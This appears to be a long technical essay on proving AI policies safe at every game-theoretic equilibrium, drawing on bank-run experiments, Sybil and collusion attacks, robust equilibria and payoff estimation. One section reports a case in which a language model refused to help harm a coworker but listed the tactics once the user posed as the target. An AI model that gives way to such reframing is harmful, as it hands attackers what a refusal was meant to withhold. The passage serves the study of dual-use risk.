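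When the required share was 50 percent or less, every session stayed close to the no-run equilibrium or moved to it. At 80 percent or more, every session ended up in a run or close to one. At 70 percent, three sessions started in a run and stayed there, three started with seven or eight people waiting and slid into a run, one settled on waiting, and one fluctuated between six and eight people waiting. More people waited at the start of the 70 percent phase if earlier phases had been easier. The journal version, *Experimental evidence of bank runs as pure coordination failures* (Arifovic, Jiang and Xu, 2013), calls this middle range an indeterminacy region.

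For the fund under the open policy, the required share is about 43 percent, so ten students would probably not run on it. The policy still fails to meet the all-equilibria guarantee. That caution seems justified, because the forecast could easily be wrong for other people or in other conditions.

Group size is one such condition. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) had 1,246 people play nearly the same game for 50 paid rounds, in groups of either 10 or 78 to 90. In the riskier version, 70 percent of the group had to wait for waiting to pay as much as withdrawing. In the safer version, 50 percent had to wait. Before each round, everyone saw a random forecast that either many or few people would withdraw.

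| Share that must wait | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 wait | 4 wait |
| 70 percent | 5 run, 5 wait, 2 follow the forecast | 8 run |

In the riskier version, small and large groups began with similar rates of withdrawal, but their rates then diverged. The paper considers seven theoretical rules for selecting an equilibrium, and none of them predicts a difference between groups of 10 and groups of 100. A developer who tested a policy on small groups could therefore see most of them reach the good equilibrium, then release the policy to a population that ends up in the bad one. How the population grows may also matter. The paper cites an experiment in which Weber (2006) preserved efficient outcomes by enlarging groups gradually and telling newcomers about the group's history.

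Noise also affects which equilibrium people reach. *Bank runs as coordination failures* (Garratt and Keister, 2009) found that runs were rare when people knew how many depositors would need their money, but frequent when that number was random. People also withdrew more often when they had several chances to do so. The working-paper version, *Bank Runs* (Garratt), explains that the experimenters forced some randomly chosen people to withdraw. Runs were frequent even when these forced withdrawals were unlikely to break the bank. A real fund has such withdrawals every day, and its investors usually have more than one chance to withdraw.

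### Signals without information

Sometimes a public announcement determines which equilibrium people reach, even though it contains no information about the game. Economists call this a *sunspot*. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, tested such announcements in a market with five buyers and five sellers. The market had several equilibria, none better for everyone than another. The announcements always influenced the result in a closed-book call market, which collects orders out of the other traders' sight and executes them together. They influenced it only occasionally in a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers arrive. For an announcement to have an effect, the traders also needed a common understanding of what it meant.

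*Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2018) also reports that some groups followed irrelevant announcements, in a simulated economy where one equilibrium was better for everyone. Other groups seemed to settle at the high or the low equilibrium. The effect is fragile, however. In the riskier bank game of 2020, only two of the twelve small groups and none of the large groups ended up following the forecasts.

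An AI that publishes forecasts of what people will do may itself supply a sunspot signal. If the signal leads people to one Nash equilibrium and they stay there, a guarantee that holds at every Nash equilibrium covers the result. But people may instead keep switching together between equilibria as the signal changes, which game theorists call a *correlated equilibrium*. A specification that forbids sudden swings in withdrawals could then fail, even though withdrawals are steady at each Nash equilibrium. If the specification is about change over time, the modeller has to choose a solution concept that includes such switching.

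### Runs on real banks

Laboratory games keep the bank healthy on purpose, so that any run must come from people's expectations. Outside the laboratory, the bank's health seems to explain a great deal. Luck, Correia and Verner conclude from a database of more than 3,000 runs that poor fundamentals, such as bad assets, are central to when runs occur and to when they do serious economic damage. They write on Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, that this evidence tempers the view that small shocks can set off self-fulfilling runs with outsized effects.

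That is a real objection to treating every equilibrium as possible. But Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner find signs of coordination in their study of bank runs and payments. Many banks with similarly bad fundamentals did not suffer a run, and publicly traded banks were overrepresented among those that did. The two findings are compatible because fundamentals can show which banks are vulnerable without showing which of those banks depositors will run on.

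The case for checking every equilibrium is therefore strongest in the middle range, where a run and no run are both plausible and small differences determine which happens. Outside that range, experience with similar games can predict the result, and a verifier that doesn't use the prediction will reject some policies that would have worked. Rejecting them seems justified when the harm is serious, because a forecast from one experiment may not hold if the number of people or what they know changes.

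### Behaviour that no equilibrium describes

The same experiments give weaker support to the claim that people end up at an equilibrium. When effort was free in the minimum-effort game, choosing 7 could never lower a person's payoff, yet 16 percent of people chose something else at first. By the fifth round, 4 percent still had not reached 7. If each person in a group of 15 independently falls short with probability 0.04, at least one will do so in 46 percent of rounds. A specification that depends on the least cooperative person would fail in those rounds.

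Whether a group reaches an equilibrium also depends on how that is defined. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues counted a group as reaching one if at least 80 percent of its members played the corresponding strategy in the last ten rounds. Every group met this criterion. But a group of 80 could meet it with up to 16 people playing other strategies, and a proof about exact equilibria does not cover them.

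Some of this is deliberate. Arifovic, Jiang and Xu used data from their 2011 sessions to estimate how often students who had just withdrawn, and knew that withdrawing had paid better, would still try waiting in the next round. When seven people needed to wait and only three had, their formula gives about 21 percent. When nobody had waited, it gives about 6 percent. The students who tried waiting were giving up a little money in the hope that others would join them. This is sensible over many rounds, but it is not a best response to what the others are doing now.

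Other departures look more like fear. In *Panic bank runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García, 2018), depositors withdrew after seeing others withdraw, even when in theory they should have left their money in the bank. They overestimated the probability that a run was under way, and those more averse to losses behaved differently from the rest.

*Preventing (panic) bank runs*, also by Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia, is the closest thing to a direct test of an all-equilibria guarantee. Depositors in the experiment could move their money to a priority account, which earned less than an ordinary deposit but paid out even in a run. For anyone who did not need cash, this account was always better than withdrawing, so in theory no run should happen. The option reduced runs but did not eliminate them. Some depositors would therefore still have run even if a verifier had approved the bank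 based on a correct proof from the theory.

Markets don't always reach the predicted equilibrium either. A famous experiment by Plott and Sunder (1988) supported the idea that prices come to reflect all the information traders collectively hold. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated key parts of the experiment and failed to replicate the results.

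### Resting points and cycles

Defenders of equilibrium can reasonably reply that people don't need to work out an equilibrium in their heads, because they can learn their way to it. Suppose everyone keeps moving towards the options that have worked better for them. If this process settles, nobody has a better option left, or they would still be moving, so the point where it settles is a Nash equilibrium.

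Crawford illustrates this with a small game. Members of a large population meet in random pairs and choose effort 1 or 2. Effort 1 always yields a payoff of 1, while effort 2 yields 2 if the partner also chooses it and 0 otherwise. If fewer than half of the population choose effort 1, effort 2 has the higher average payoff and spreads until everyone chooses it. If more than half choose effort 1, effort 1 spreads instead. An exact half-and-half split is also an equilibrium, but even the slightest disturbance moves the population away from it. A verifier that checks all equilibria therefore includes some that learners would hardly ever stay at, which makes the check more cautious than necessary but no less safe.

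This reply has a limit because people's learning may never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose 100 drivers choose every morning between two equally good roads, each of which gets slower as more cars use it. The specification allows at most 70 cars on either road. If no driver randomises, the only equilibria have 50 cars on each road. At equilibria where some drivers do randomise, more than 70 cars use one road less than once in 10,000 mornings. A specification that tolerates this small risk therefore holds at every equilibrium. But if all the drivers start on the same road and each morning choose the road that was emptier the day before, all 100 cars switch back and forth for ever, and every morning violates the specification.

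If only a tenth of the drivers on the busier road switch each morning, its traffic falls from 100 to 90, 81, 73 and then 66 cars, and later stays near 50. So the same game can be safe in the long run or never safe, depending on how people learn, and the verifier can't determine which from the equilibria alone.

Cycles occur in experiments as well as in made-up examples. In laboratory markets, prices have circled as Herbert Scarf predicted in 1960 for certain economies. Some learning rules have general guarantees, but for no-regret learning, for instance, the guarantee is only that average play over time approaches the looser *coarse correlated equilibrium*.

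### How people adapt to deployed algorithms

There is still little direct evidence on AI systems. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, examine randomised trials in which an algorithm advises a human who makes the final decision, as in healthcare. They write that the designs and analyses of such trials have historically ignored how people's decisions change as they get used to the algorithm. They define effects that account for this adaptation and propose a trial design for estimating them. Most older trials therefore provide little evidence about whether behaviour had settled when measurement ended.

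The most worrying field result comes from *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a large randomised experiment that followed users of an online platform for two months. It found that the algorithm's own learning could outweigh the intended effect of a change and even reverse it. Ordinary A/B tests compare two versions of a system over a short period, so they mostly measure the initial response. A verifier whose model of people is based on such a test might get even the direction of their reaction wrong.

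People may also respond to what they think the algorithm does to everyone else. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) points out that research on algorithmic advice has focused on decisions where other people's choices don't matter. In a market, someone who expects competitors to follow the advice may follow it less. A response game can describe this reasoning, but that doesn't mean people do it correctly. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), a theoretical study of people who adapt to systems such as credit scoring, notes that influential earlier models assume users know the classifier perfectly and can compute their best response to it.

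The position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that adaptation goes well beyond individual users. When employers introduce algorithmic screening, applicants may rewrite their résumés, recruiters may change their criteria, and personnel departments may revise their procedures. Pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose some of their flying skills. The pilot example is especially hard for an equilibrium analysis because the pilots' abilities change as well as their choices, and the equilibrium shifts as those abilities change.

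### Harm before people settle

Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the strategies people use in successive rounds after the AI's release, and suppose that they reach an equilibrium in round $T$ and stay there. The proof shows that $o(\pi, \sigma_t)$ is acceptable from round $T$ onwards, but it does not cover the earlier rounds or give a bound on $T$. In the safer bank game of 2020, all the large groups ended up waiting, but 23 percent of their members withdrew in the first paid round, compared with an average of 4 percent over the whole game. One large group in the riskier game kept responding to the forecasts until about round 39.

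People may have to adapt again each time the AI's policy changes. If they need ten weeks to settle into an equilibrium and the developers change the policy every eight, the system may never reach any of the equilibria that the verifier checked, even if each version passes. Developers who rely on an all-equilibria guarantee should therefore measure how long people take to adapt and wait longer than that between changes.

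A proof that covers every equilibrium may be enough for harm that people can undo, such as a refused payment or a slow week on the roads. There is good reason to check every equilibrium before accepting such a risk, given the split results in the middle range of the bank games and the median-effort groups that stayed wherever they began. Irreversible harm needs a stronger guarantee, because the early rounds and the panics under a supposedly run-proof account show that people can do damage that no equilibrium predicts. The capped fund's limit on early sales already has such a guarantee, because it holds however people behave. A crash at the crossing calls for the same protection, since drivers may not survive to learn from it.

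## When the model leaves out some of the players

People may settle quickly into an equilibrium of a game that the verifier never checked. An equilibrium is defined for a finite list of players, which Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) write as $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. The strategies, the payoffs and the equilibrium set all depend on this list. A model that omits a player is not the complete world model that Dalrymple and colleagues require, but the verifier takes the list as given and cannot detect the omission.

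### An outsider in the fund

With a cap of two payments, the fund's AI never has to refuse anyone at equilibrium. The proof assumes ten investors who hold one account each and care only about what the fund pays them. Suppose instead that one outsider controls three of the ten accounts and has a bet elsewhere that pays if the AI ever refuses a request.

If everybody waits, his three accounts bring him 4.5. If he asks with all three, the AI pays two of them 1 each and refuses the third, which receives 1.41 at maturity, so he gets 3.41. Forcing a refusal therefore costs him about 1.09, and any bet that pays more than that makes it worthwhile. The other seven investors still do best by waiting. With such a bet, the real game has only one equilibrium, in which the AI breaks rule two.

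Rule one still holds, because its proof covers any human behavior. Rule two fails only because the outsider has both three accounts and a bet. Without the bet, he would rather have the 4.5, and with only one account he couldn't force a refusal, because the AI would pay him.

A larger fund is no harder to attack if the cap stays at two. With 1,000 investors, three accounts are still enough, and the attack costs the outsider about 1.00. If the cap is a fifth of the investors, he needs 201 accounts and loses about 100. Scaling the cap with the fund is therefore an easy precaution. In the ten-person fund, if the cap were raised to five, he would need six accounts and lose about 2.88, but his attack would then also break rule one.

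*Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) makes a general argument of this kind about cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, which anyone can join anonymously. Suppose such a system is safe as long as nobody does anything that loses them money. Some loss-making behaviour must then be able to break it, or the assumption would be unnecessary. A newcomer can bet in another market that the currency will fall, break the system and collect the winnings. The behaviour looks irrational within the first system alone, but it is profitable when the bet is included. Ford and Böhme conclude that designers of open systems must either protect them against arbitrary behaviour or close them, with verified identities and legal penalties.

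They call this a rough, informal sketch, but suggest that some real attacks may be examples, such as those in which somebody gains control of most of a currency's computing power. The attacker needs somebody to take the other side of the bet. A published proof that the fund never refuses anyone could help him find that person, since people who trust it would offer him good odds. Identity checks would show the fund's manager who owns the three accounts, but not what the owner has bet on elsewhere.

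### One person under several names

The outsider's accounts are an example of a problem auction designers know well. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies online auctions that sell several goods at once and let people bid on combinations. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, the goods go to the bidders who together report the highest value for them. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value the other bidders receive. If everyone uses one name, honest bidding is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do.

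Suppose two people bid for two goods:

| | Good 1 alone | Good 2 alone | Both goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder A** | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| **Bidder B** | 0 | 0 | 12 |

If A bids under one name, it wins both goods and pays 12, because B would otherwise have received them and values them at 12. But A can register twice, bidding 7 for good 1 under one name and 7 for good 2 under the other. Both bids win. Without the first bid, the goods would go to B, who values them at 12. With it, the other bidders receive a reported value of 7, all from A's second name. A therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5 under the first name. It also pays 5 under the second, so it gets both goods for 10 instead of 12.

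Here only the seller loses, but the same trick can give the goods to the wrong bidder. If A values each good at only 5.5, B should win, since B's 12 is more than A's total of 11. By bidding 7 under each of two names, A still gets both goods for 10 and makes a profit of 1. Exaggerating under a single name would not work, because A would have to pay 12.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can always give the goods to those who value them most and also ensure that bidding honestly under one name is always best. Suppose such an auction existed. One person bids 7 for good 1, another bids 7 for good 2, and a third bids 12 for the pair. The first two must win. The first would still win with any bid just above 5, so the auction can't charge her more than about 5, or she would do better to bid less. The same holds for the second. One person using two names could therefore get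 both goods for about 10, and the auction has to offer him that price under one name too, or he would gain by using the second name. But then someone who values the pair at 11, and would lose to the bid of 12 if he were honest, gains by claiming to value it at 14, so honest bidding isn't always best.

Ensuring that bidders never gain from using false names can greatly reduce the value an auction guarantees. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) cites a limit on such auctions ("Sybils" is the security term for fake identities). Under some minor assumptions, an auction of this kind with $m$ goods can guarantee at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best achievable value, which is two thirds for two goods and one fifth for nine.

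The alternative is to keep the VCG auction and add the false names to the model. Yokoo and colleagues show that false names bring no advantage when the goods are substitutes, such as identical items where each extra one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) describes a broader class of bidders for whom an attack can make the allocation arbitrarily bad. But *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a result that the auction still achieves a reasonable total value if bidders know one another's values, those values meet certain conditions, and the game with false names has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A verifier could use a theorem of this type because it already accounts for the false names.

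### An unknown number of people

Sometimes the modeller knows what kinds of people will take part but not how many. Myerson (1998), in *Population uncertainty and Poisson games*, introduced games in which the number of players is random, with a Poisson distribution that depends only on the expected number. Milchtaich generalises this to games in which chance also decides which types take part.

The expected number of players can determine how many equilibria there are. In *Group size as selection device*, De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) give the example of an online platform for practising a foreign language. One person in seven always subscribes, one in seven never does, and the other five in seven are undecided. Staying out is worth 0.6 to an undecided person. Subscribing is worth 1 if at least one other person subscribes and 0 otherwise.

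Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of people. If all the undecided people subscribe, the chance that a subscriber finds somebody else there is $1 - e^{-6\lambda/7}$, which exceeds 0.6 when $\lambda$ is above 1.07. If only the enthusiasts subscribe, the chance is $1 - e^{-\lambda/7}$, which exceeds 0.6 when $\lambda$ is above 6.41. There is only one equilibrium when $\lambda$ is below 1.07, where the undecided stay out, or above 6.41, where they subscribe. In between there are three equilibria, including one in which they all stay out and one in which they all subscribe.

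A verifier that assumes an expected ten people would therefore find only one equilibrium and approve a policy that depends on a busy platform. If the true expected number is five, the same policy also has an equilibrium in which the platform is nearly empty. The modeller should give the verifier a range for $\lambda$ and ask for a proof that holds for every value in that range.

De Sinopoli and colleagues also show that essentially only one equilibrium remains if each person has slightly imprecise information about the expected number of people. This is useful for prediction, but it replaces an assumption about how many people there are with one about the errors in their information, and the new assumption is probably harder to check.

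### People who act together

Even with a complete list of players, a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from changes that one player makes alone. Suppose all ten accounts in the fund have different owners, and one owner holds a bet that pays 2 if the AI refuses a request. She can't force a refusal by herself, and nobody else wants to ask, so "nobody asks" is still the only equilibrium, and the policy passes even if the verifier knows about the bet. But if she persuades two friends to ask with her, the three together lose 1.09 and the bet pays her 2, so she can compensate her friends and still make a profit.

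The sums are the same as for the outsider with three accounts. Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bidding as a very restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out online because another email address costs almost nothing.

AI assistants could have a similar effect without any agreement between their users. If three investors let the same assistant manage their accounts, one program makes all three decisions, but the model still includes three players who decide separately. If the assistant reacts to bad news by asking for all their money at once, the fund's AI has to refuse one of the investors. The assistant's developer may also have its own interests, such as a fee for every withdrawal, but the model doesn't include the developer as a player.

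### Advice that an attacker can also use

An omitted player may be an enemy of the people the AI is supposed to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) begins with a small demonstration. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 declined to help a user make a coworker unhappy, but it listed the tactics when the user claimed to be the target of such a plan and asked what to expect. Someone planning the harm could ask the second question just as easily.

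To find out whether this conflict is unavoidable, Mattsson and colleagues model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses among the rows of a table $A$ and the attacker among its columns, and either may randomise. If $p$ and $q$ are their probabilities, the defender's average payoff is $p^\top A q$. The defender's optimal strategy gives her the highest payoff she can guarantee, called the value of the game, and the attacker's optimal strategy holds her down to it. Both know the table but may lack the computing power to find their optimal strategies. The AI has no such limit and can advise them. The following conditions cannot all hold:

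- In every game, the advice lets the defender compute her optimal strategy.
- In at least one game, the attacker can't compute his.
- The AI doesn't know who is asking, so the attacker can obtain the same advice and everything needed to interpret it.

The proof assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations and problems of similar difficulty. It covers all games except those with certain coincidental ties. Finding the attacker's optimal strategy is hard from scratch but easy given the defender's strategy. The attacker finds the columns that do best against the defender's strategy, then solves linear equations for the mixture of those columns that makes all the rows the defender uses equally good for her. Advice that always works for the defender is therefore enough for the attacker too. As long as the attacker can't solve every game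 unaided, any two of the conditions are compatible. For example, an AI that says nothing meets the last two.

The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because a defender who plays her optimal strategy gets at least the value of the game whatever the attacker knows. Sharing the advice only removes what she might have gained from the attacker's mistakes. Mattsson and colleagues also acknowledge that most real interactions aren't zero-sum and that no actual AI has unlimited computing power.

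Their examples about information are more relevant to missing players. In one, a user can guess which of two equally likely situations holds or decline to guess, and a wrong guess gives her −10. At the same time, an attacker chooses left or right. Without the AI, she declines, the attacker chooses right, and she gets 3. If the AI privately tells her the answer and the attacker still chooses right, she gets 4. But an attacker who knows about the AI expects her to guess correctly and switches to left, so she gets 2. A world model that treated the attacker's choice as fixed would show the AI helping her, when it actually makes her worse off.

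An AI can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing what to reveal. Another example has four equally likely situations. Publicly revealing the situation helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender's average payoff stays at 1/2, but if it does so only in the two where this helps her, the average rises to 3/4.

Mattsson and colleagues also suggest screening users, or asking follow-up questions that a real target could answer more easily than an attacker. They warn that an attacker will imitate a defender as long as the advice is worth the effort. They leave games in which the players act through AI systems for later work, so the theorem doesn't cover the shared assistant in the fund.

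### Allowing for a few unknown players

Since nobody can list every outsider, one repair is to require that an equilibrium withstand a limited number of them. Abraham and colleagues call a combination of strategies $\sigma$ *k-resilient* if no member of any group of up to $k$ players can gain when the group changes its strategies together. They call it *t-immune* if no group of up to $t$ players can make anyone outside the group worse off, whatever the group does. A *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium combines these ideas. For every group $C$ of at most $k$ players and every separate group $T$ of at most $t$ players,

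$$u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ \geq\ u_i(\sigma_{-(C \cup T)}, \phi_C, \tau_T) \quad \text{for every } i \in C,\ \text{every } \phi_C \text{ and every } \tau_T.$$

Here $\tau_T$ is anything the players in $T$ might do, and $\phi_C$ is any plan the colluding group might adopt. The condition means that collusion brings no gain even when $t$ other players behave arbitrarily. A later paper, *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007), explicitly adds $t$-immunity to the definition. It also suggests thinking of the $t$ players as rational people whose payoffs nobody else knows, which describes the outsider in the fund well.

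Simply replacing "Nash" with "(k,t)-robust" in the all-equilibria guarantee would be a mistake, because fewer combinations are robust and the guarantee could become weaker if the verifier had fewer to check. The replacement does help when no robust equilibrium exists, because the guarantee requires at least one. In the fund with the owner who recruits two friends, "nobody asks" is the only Nash equilibrium and it isn't 3-resilient, so the policy rightly fails.

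A stronger guarantee keeps every Nash equilibrium and adds the arbitrary players to the safety condition:

$$o\big(\pi, (\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T)\big) \in S \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in E(\pi),\ \text{every } T \text{ with } |T| \leq t \text{ and every } \tau_T.$$

When $t = 0$, this is the all-equilibria guarantee. As $t$ increases, it moves towards an all-behaviours guarantee, which it reaches when $t$ equals the number of players, since everyone may then do anything.

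The capped fund meets this condition for $t = 2$, because the AI can pay two investors who ask unexpectedly and keep both rules, and the others still do best by waiting, whatever those two do. At $t = 3$ the condition fails, and no other cap would help. Strict $t$-immunity is less suitable here because it rules out small losses that the specification allows. A single early payment reduces what each of the others receives from 1.5 to 1.46, so "nobody asks" isn't even 1-immune.

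*Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2013) gives a way to compute robust equilibria in games where several players move at once. It translates the original game into a two-player game called the deviator game. Equilibria without randomisation in the original game correspond to winning strategies in the deviator game.

Tolerance also requires enough well-behaved players. The 2007 paper gives conditions under which players can achieve, just by talking to one another, what they could achieve with a trusted mediator. If $n > 3k + 3t$, they can always do so without knowing one another's payoffs. Ten players can therefore tolerate two colluders and one arbitrary player. If they know the payoffs and can punish anyone who deviates, $n > 2k + 3t$ is enough, so the same ten players can tolerate a third colluder. These numbers don't apply directly to an AI policy, but they show how much assumptions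 about what people want can help the proof.

Designers of distributed computer systems make a similar trade. Classical methods for getting computers to agree work only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. *TRAP* (2021) seeks agreement even when rational and arbitrary participants together make up a third or more, by relying on the rational ones to avoid a punishment. This allows more untrustworthy participants, but only as long as the punishment costs the rational ones more than they could earn elsewhere. Ford and Böhme's argument applies to this assumption, because a large enough outside bet turns a rational participant into an arbitrary one. If accounts are easy to open, the outsider can also exceed a limit of $t$ arbitrary accounts alone, by opening $t + 1$.

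### Proofs for any number of participants

Another repair is to prove the specification for every possible number of participants at once. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) develops a technique for this and recommends it for open systems with many similar participants, such as auctions and negotiations. Some methods look for a *cutoff*, a number of agents beyond which adding more can't change whether the specification holds. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that a cutoff doesn't always exist. It allows any number of agents of several known types, and it discusses related work in which agents can join and leave while the system is running.

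The capped fund has a simple proof of this kind. If there are $n$ investors and the AI has made two payments, everyone still in the fund receives

$$\frac{1.5\,(n - 2.5)}{n - 2}$$

at maturity. This is more than 1 whenever $n$ is at least 4, so waiting is better than asking and "nobody asks" is the only equilibrium. With three investors the formula gives 0.75, and a run becomes an equilibrium again. A verifier therefore doesn't need to know how many investors the fund has, only that there are at least four.

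The programs in this literature check what agents of each type can do, regardless of what those agents want, so their results are all-behaviours guarantees for those types. The results still depend on a complete list of types. A proof for a million ordinary investors doesn't cover an outsider who holds three accounts and has placed a bet. The modeller can add a type that may do anything, but if any number of these agents can join, the check becomes an all-behaviours guarantee for the whole system.

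## When the payoffs are wrong

The verifier needs the players' payoffs as well as a complete list of players. In the fund example, the payoffs were amounts of money, and money at maturity counted as much as money today, but real investors may be short of cash or frightened. If the modelled payoffs are wrong, the real game may have an equilibrium that the verifier never checked.

### Asking people, or models of people

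The most direct way to find people's payoffs is to ask them. An investor who would accept 1.2 today in place of 1.5 at maturity values later money at 0.8 of its face value (1.2/1.5). Market researchers estimate such trade-offs with *conjoint studies*, in which people choose between hypothetical packages. But respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly, and investors who know their answers will shape the fund's rules have a reason to misreport.

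Some researchers now use language models as extra respondents. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reviews this work. One method it covers combined real and generated choices in two conjoint studies and made the estimates 25 to 80 percent more efficient. The review also cites industry tests in which accuracy fell as the target group became narrower. This loss of accuracy matters for equilibrium analysis because three unusual investors can be enough to break the fund's rule against refusals.

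Predicting individuals is harder still. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and compared this "digital twin" with the real person in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twin and person was only about 0.20. Twins given the full set of answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The twins estimated the average human answer about as well as a sample of ten people would.

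The twins were also too rational. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) similarly reports that twins behaved more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, than like human decision-makers. A developer who tested an equilibrium prediction on such twins might therefore see it confirmed even if real people would behave differently.

Other models learn directly from human choices. Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, learned from 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. When they hid the content of the tasks and the feedback, the models lost about three quarters of what they had learned, which suggests that the models do not merely continue patterns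 in a person's earlier choices, as critics had suspected. All fourteen predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments better than the best model without this training, but only three did so in eighteen unfamiliar experiments.

A new AI policy is more like an unfamiliar experiment, and Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. *General Social Agents* (2025) tries to make predictions carry over to new situations by basing simulated people on a theory of how many steps ahead players reason. It tests them against real people in games with new numbers, but these are still variants of a known game.

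All these models predict answers or choices, not payoffs. To build a response game from simulated choices, the modeller still has to infer what the simulated people want. The same difficulty arises with real people.

### Many payoffs fit the same behaviour

Suppose the fund has operated for years with a cap of two payments, and nobody has ever asked for money early. Let $d$ be the fraction of face value at which every investor values money at maturity. When everyone else waits, waiting is worth $1.5d$ and asking is worth 1, so $d$ must be at least 0.667. But when everyone else asks, waiting is worth $1.406d$, which is less than 1 if $d$ is below 0.711. At $d = 0.7$, then, everyone waiting and everyone asking are both equilibria. The fund's record therefore can't establish whether it meets the all-equilibria guarantee.

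The record is uninformative because it comes from a single equilibrium, which doesn't reveal what investors would do in a run. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) notes more generally that observations of one equilibrium often fail to capture important properties of the game.

*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies the *feasible payoff set*, which contains all payoffs that would make the observed behaviour an equilibrium. This set always includes the payoffs that are zero everywhere. As *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) explains, if every outcome is worth the same to everybody, nobody can gain by changing strategy, so every combination of strategies is an equilibrium. A verifier that had to prove safety for every feasible payoff would therefore have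 to prove it for all behaviours.

Researchers have to narrow the set by assumption, often by restricting payoffs to a simple family, such as one with a single unknown $d$. They may also choose one member of the set by a fixed rule, or assume that people make mistakes in a particular pattern. For a safety proof, keeping a range of values is better than choosing one, because the verifier can check the whole range.

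Watching for longer may not help. In an exact equilibrium, an action that a player never takes may be much worse than the alternative, but an action that the player takes even once in a million times must be exactly as good. No finite record can distinguish "never" from "almost never", and Barbara and colleagues prove that the feasible set is impossible to learn in such cases. The set can be learned if players are allowed to deviate slightly from equilibrium, but the smaller the allowed deviation, the more observations it takes to estimate the set.

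Changing the incentives can be much more informative. Suppose the fund's manager offers an investor 1.07 to withdraw early while nobody else is withdrawing. Anyone who declines must consider 1.5 at maturity worth at least 1.07 now, so their $d$ is at least 0.713. One such refusal from each investor would settle a question that years of quiet could not, as long as they respond honestly and their preferences don't change in a crisis.

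### A margin for small errors

Verification doesn't require exact payoffs if someone can bound the error. Let $u_i$ be player $i$'s true payoff and $v_i$ the modelled one, and suppose they differ by at most $\delta$ for every player and every combination of strategies. If people randomise, the true and modelled average payoffs also differ by at most $\delta$, because an average of errors cannot exceed the largest error.

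Now take any equilibrium $\sigma$ of the true game and any alternative strategy $s_i$ for player $i$. Then

$$v_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ \leq\ u_i(s_i, \sigma_{-i}) + \delta \ \leq\ u_i(\sigma) + \delta \ \leq\ v_i(\sigma) + 2\delta.$$

The first and last steps use the bound on the error. The middle step holds because no player can gain by leaving an equilibrium of the true game. Therefore no player can gain more than $2\delta$ by leaving $\sigma$ in the modelled game, which makes $\sigma$ a $2\delta$-equilibrium of that game.

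If $E_{2\delta}(\pi)$ is the set of all $2\delta$-equilibria of the modelled game, it is therefore enough to prove that

$$o(\pi, \sigma) \in S \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in E_{2\delta}(\pi).$$

The policy is then safe at every equilibrium of the true game, even though nobody knows exactly which game that is. The true game has at least one equilibrium if it has finitely many players and strategies and people may randomise.

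Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, prove this result and also show that every $2\delta$-equilibrium of the modelled game is a $4\delta$-equilibrium of the true one. So at any point in the larger set, no real player could gain more than $4\delta$ by deviating. But the verifier can't search only near the exact equilibria, because an ε-equilibrium may not be close to any of them, as *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) notes.

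Areyan Viqueria and colleagues work with simulators that return noisy payoffs, and one of their methods applies a standard statistical bound to every payoff at once. The fund has 20 average payoffs to estimate, one for asking and one for waiting at each number of other requests from zero to nine. If samples range from 0 to 1.5, the method needs about 4,700 samples of each payoff to estimate all 20 to within 0.04 with 95 percent confidence. A simulator can supply that many samples, but people reveal choices rather than payoffs, so a bound on the error in a model of people will always depend partly on judgement.

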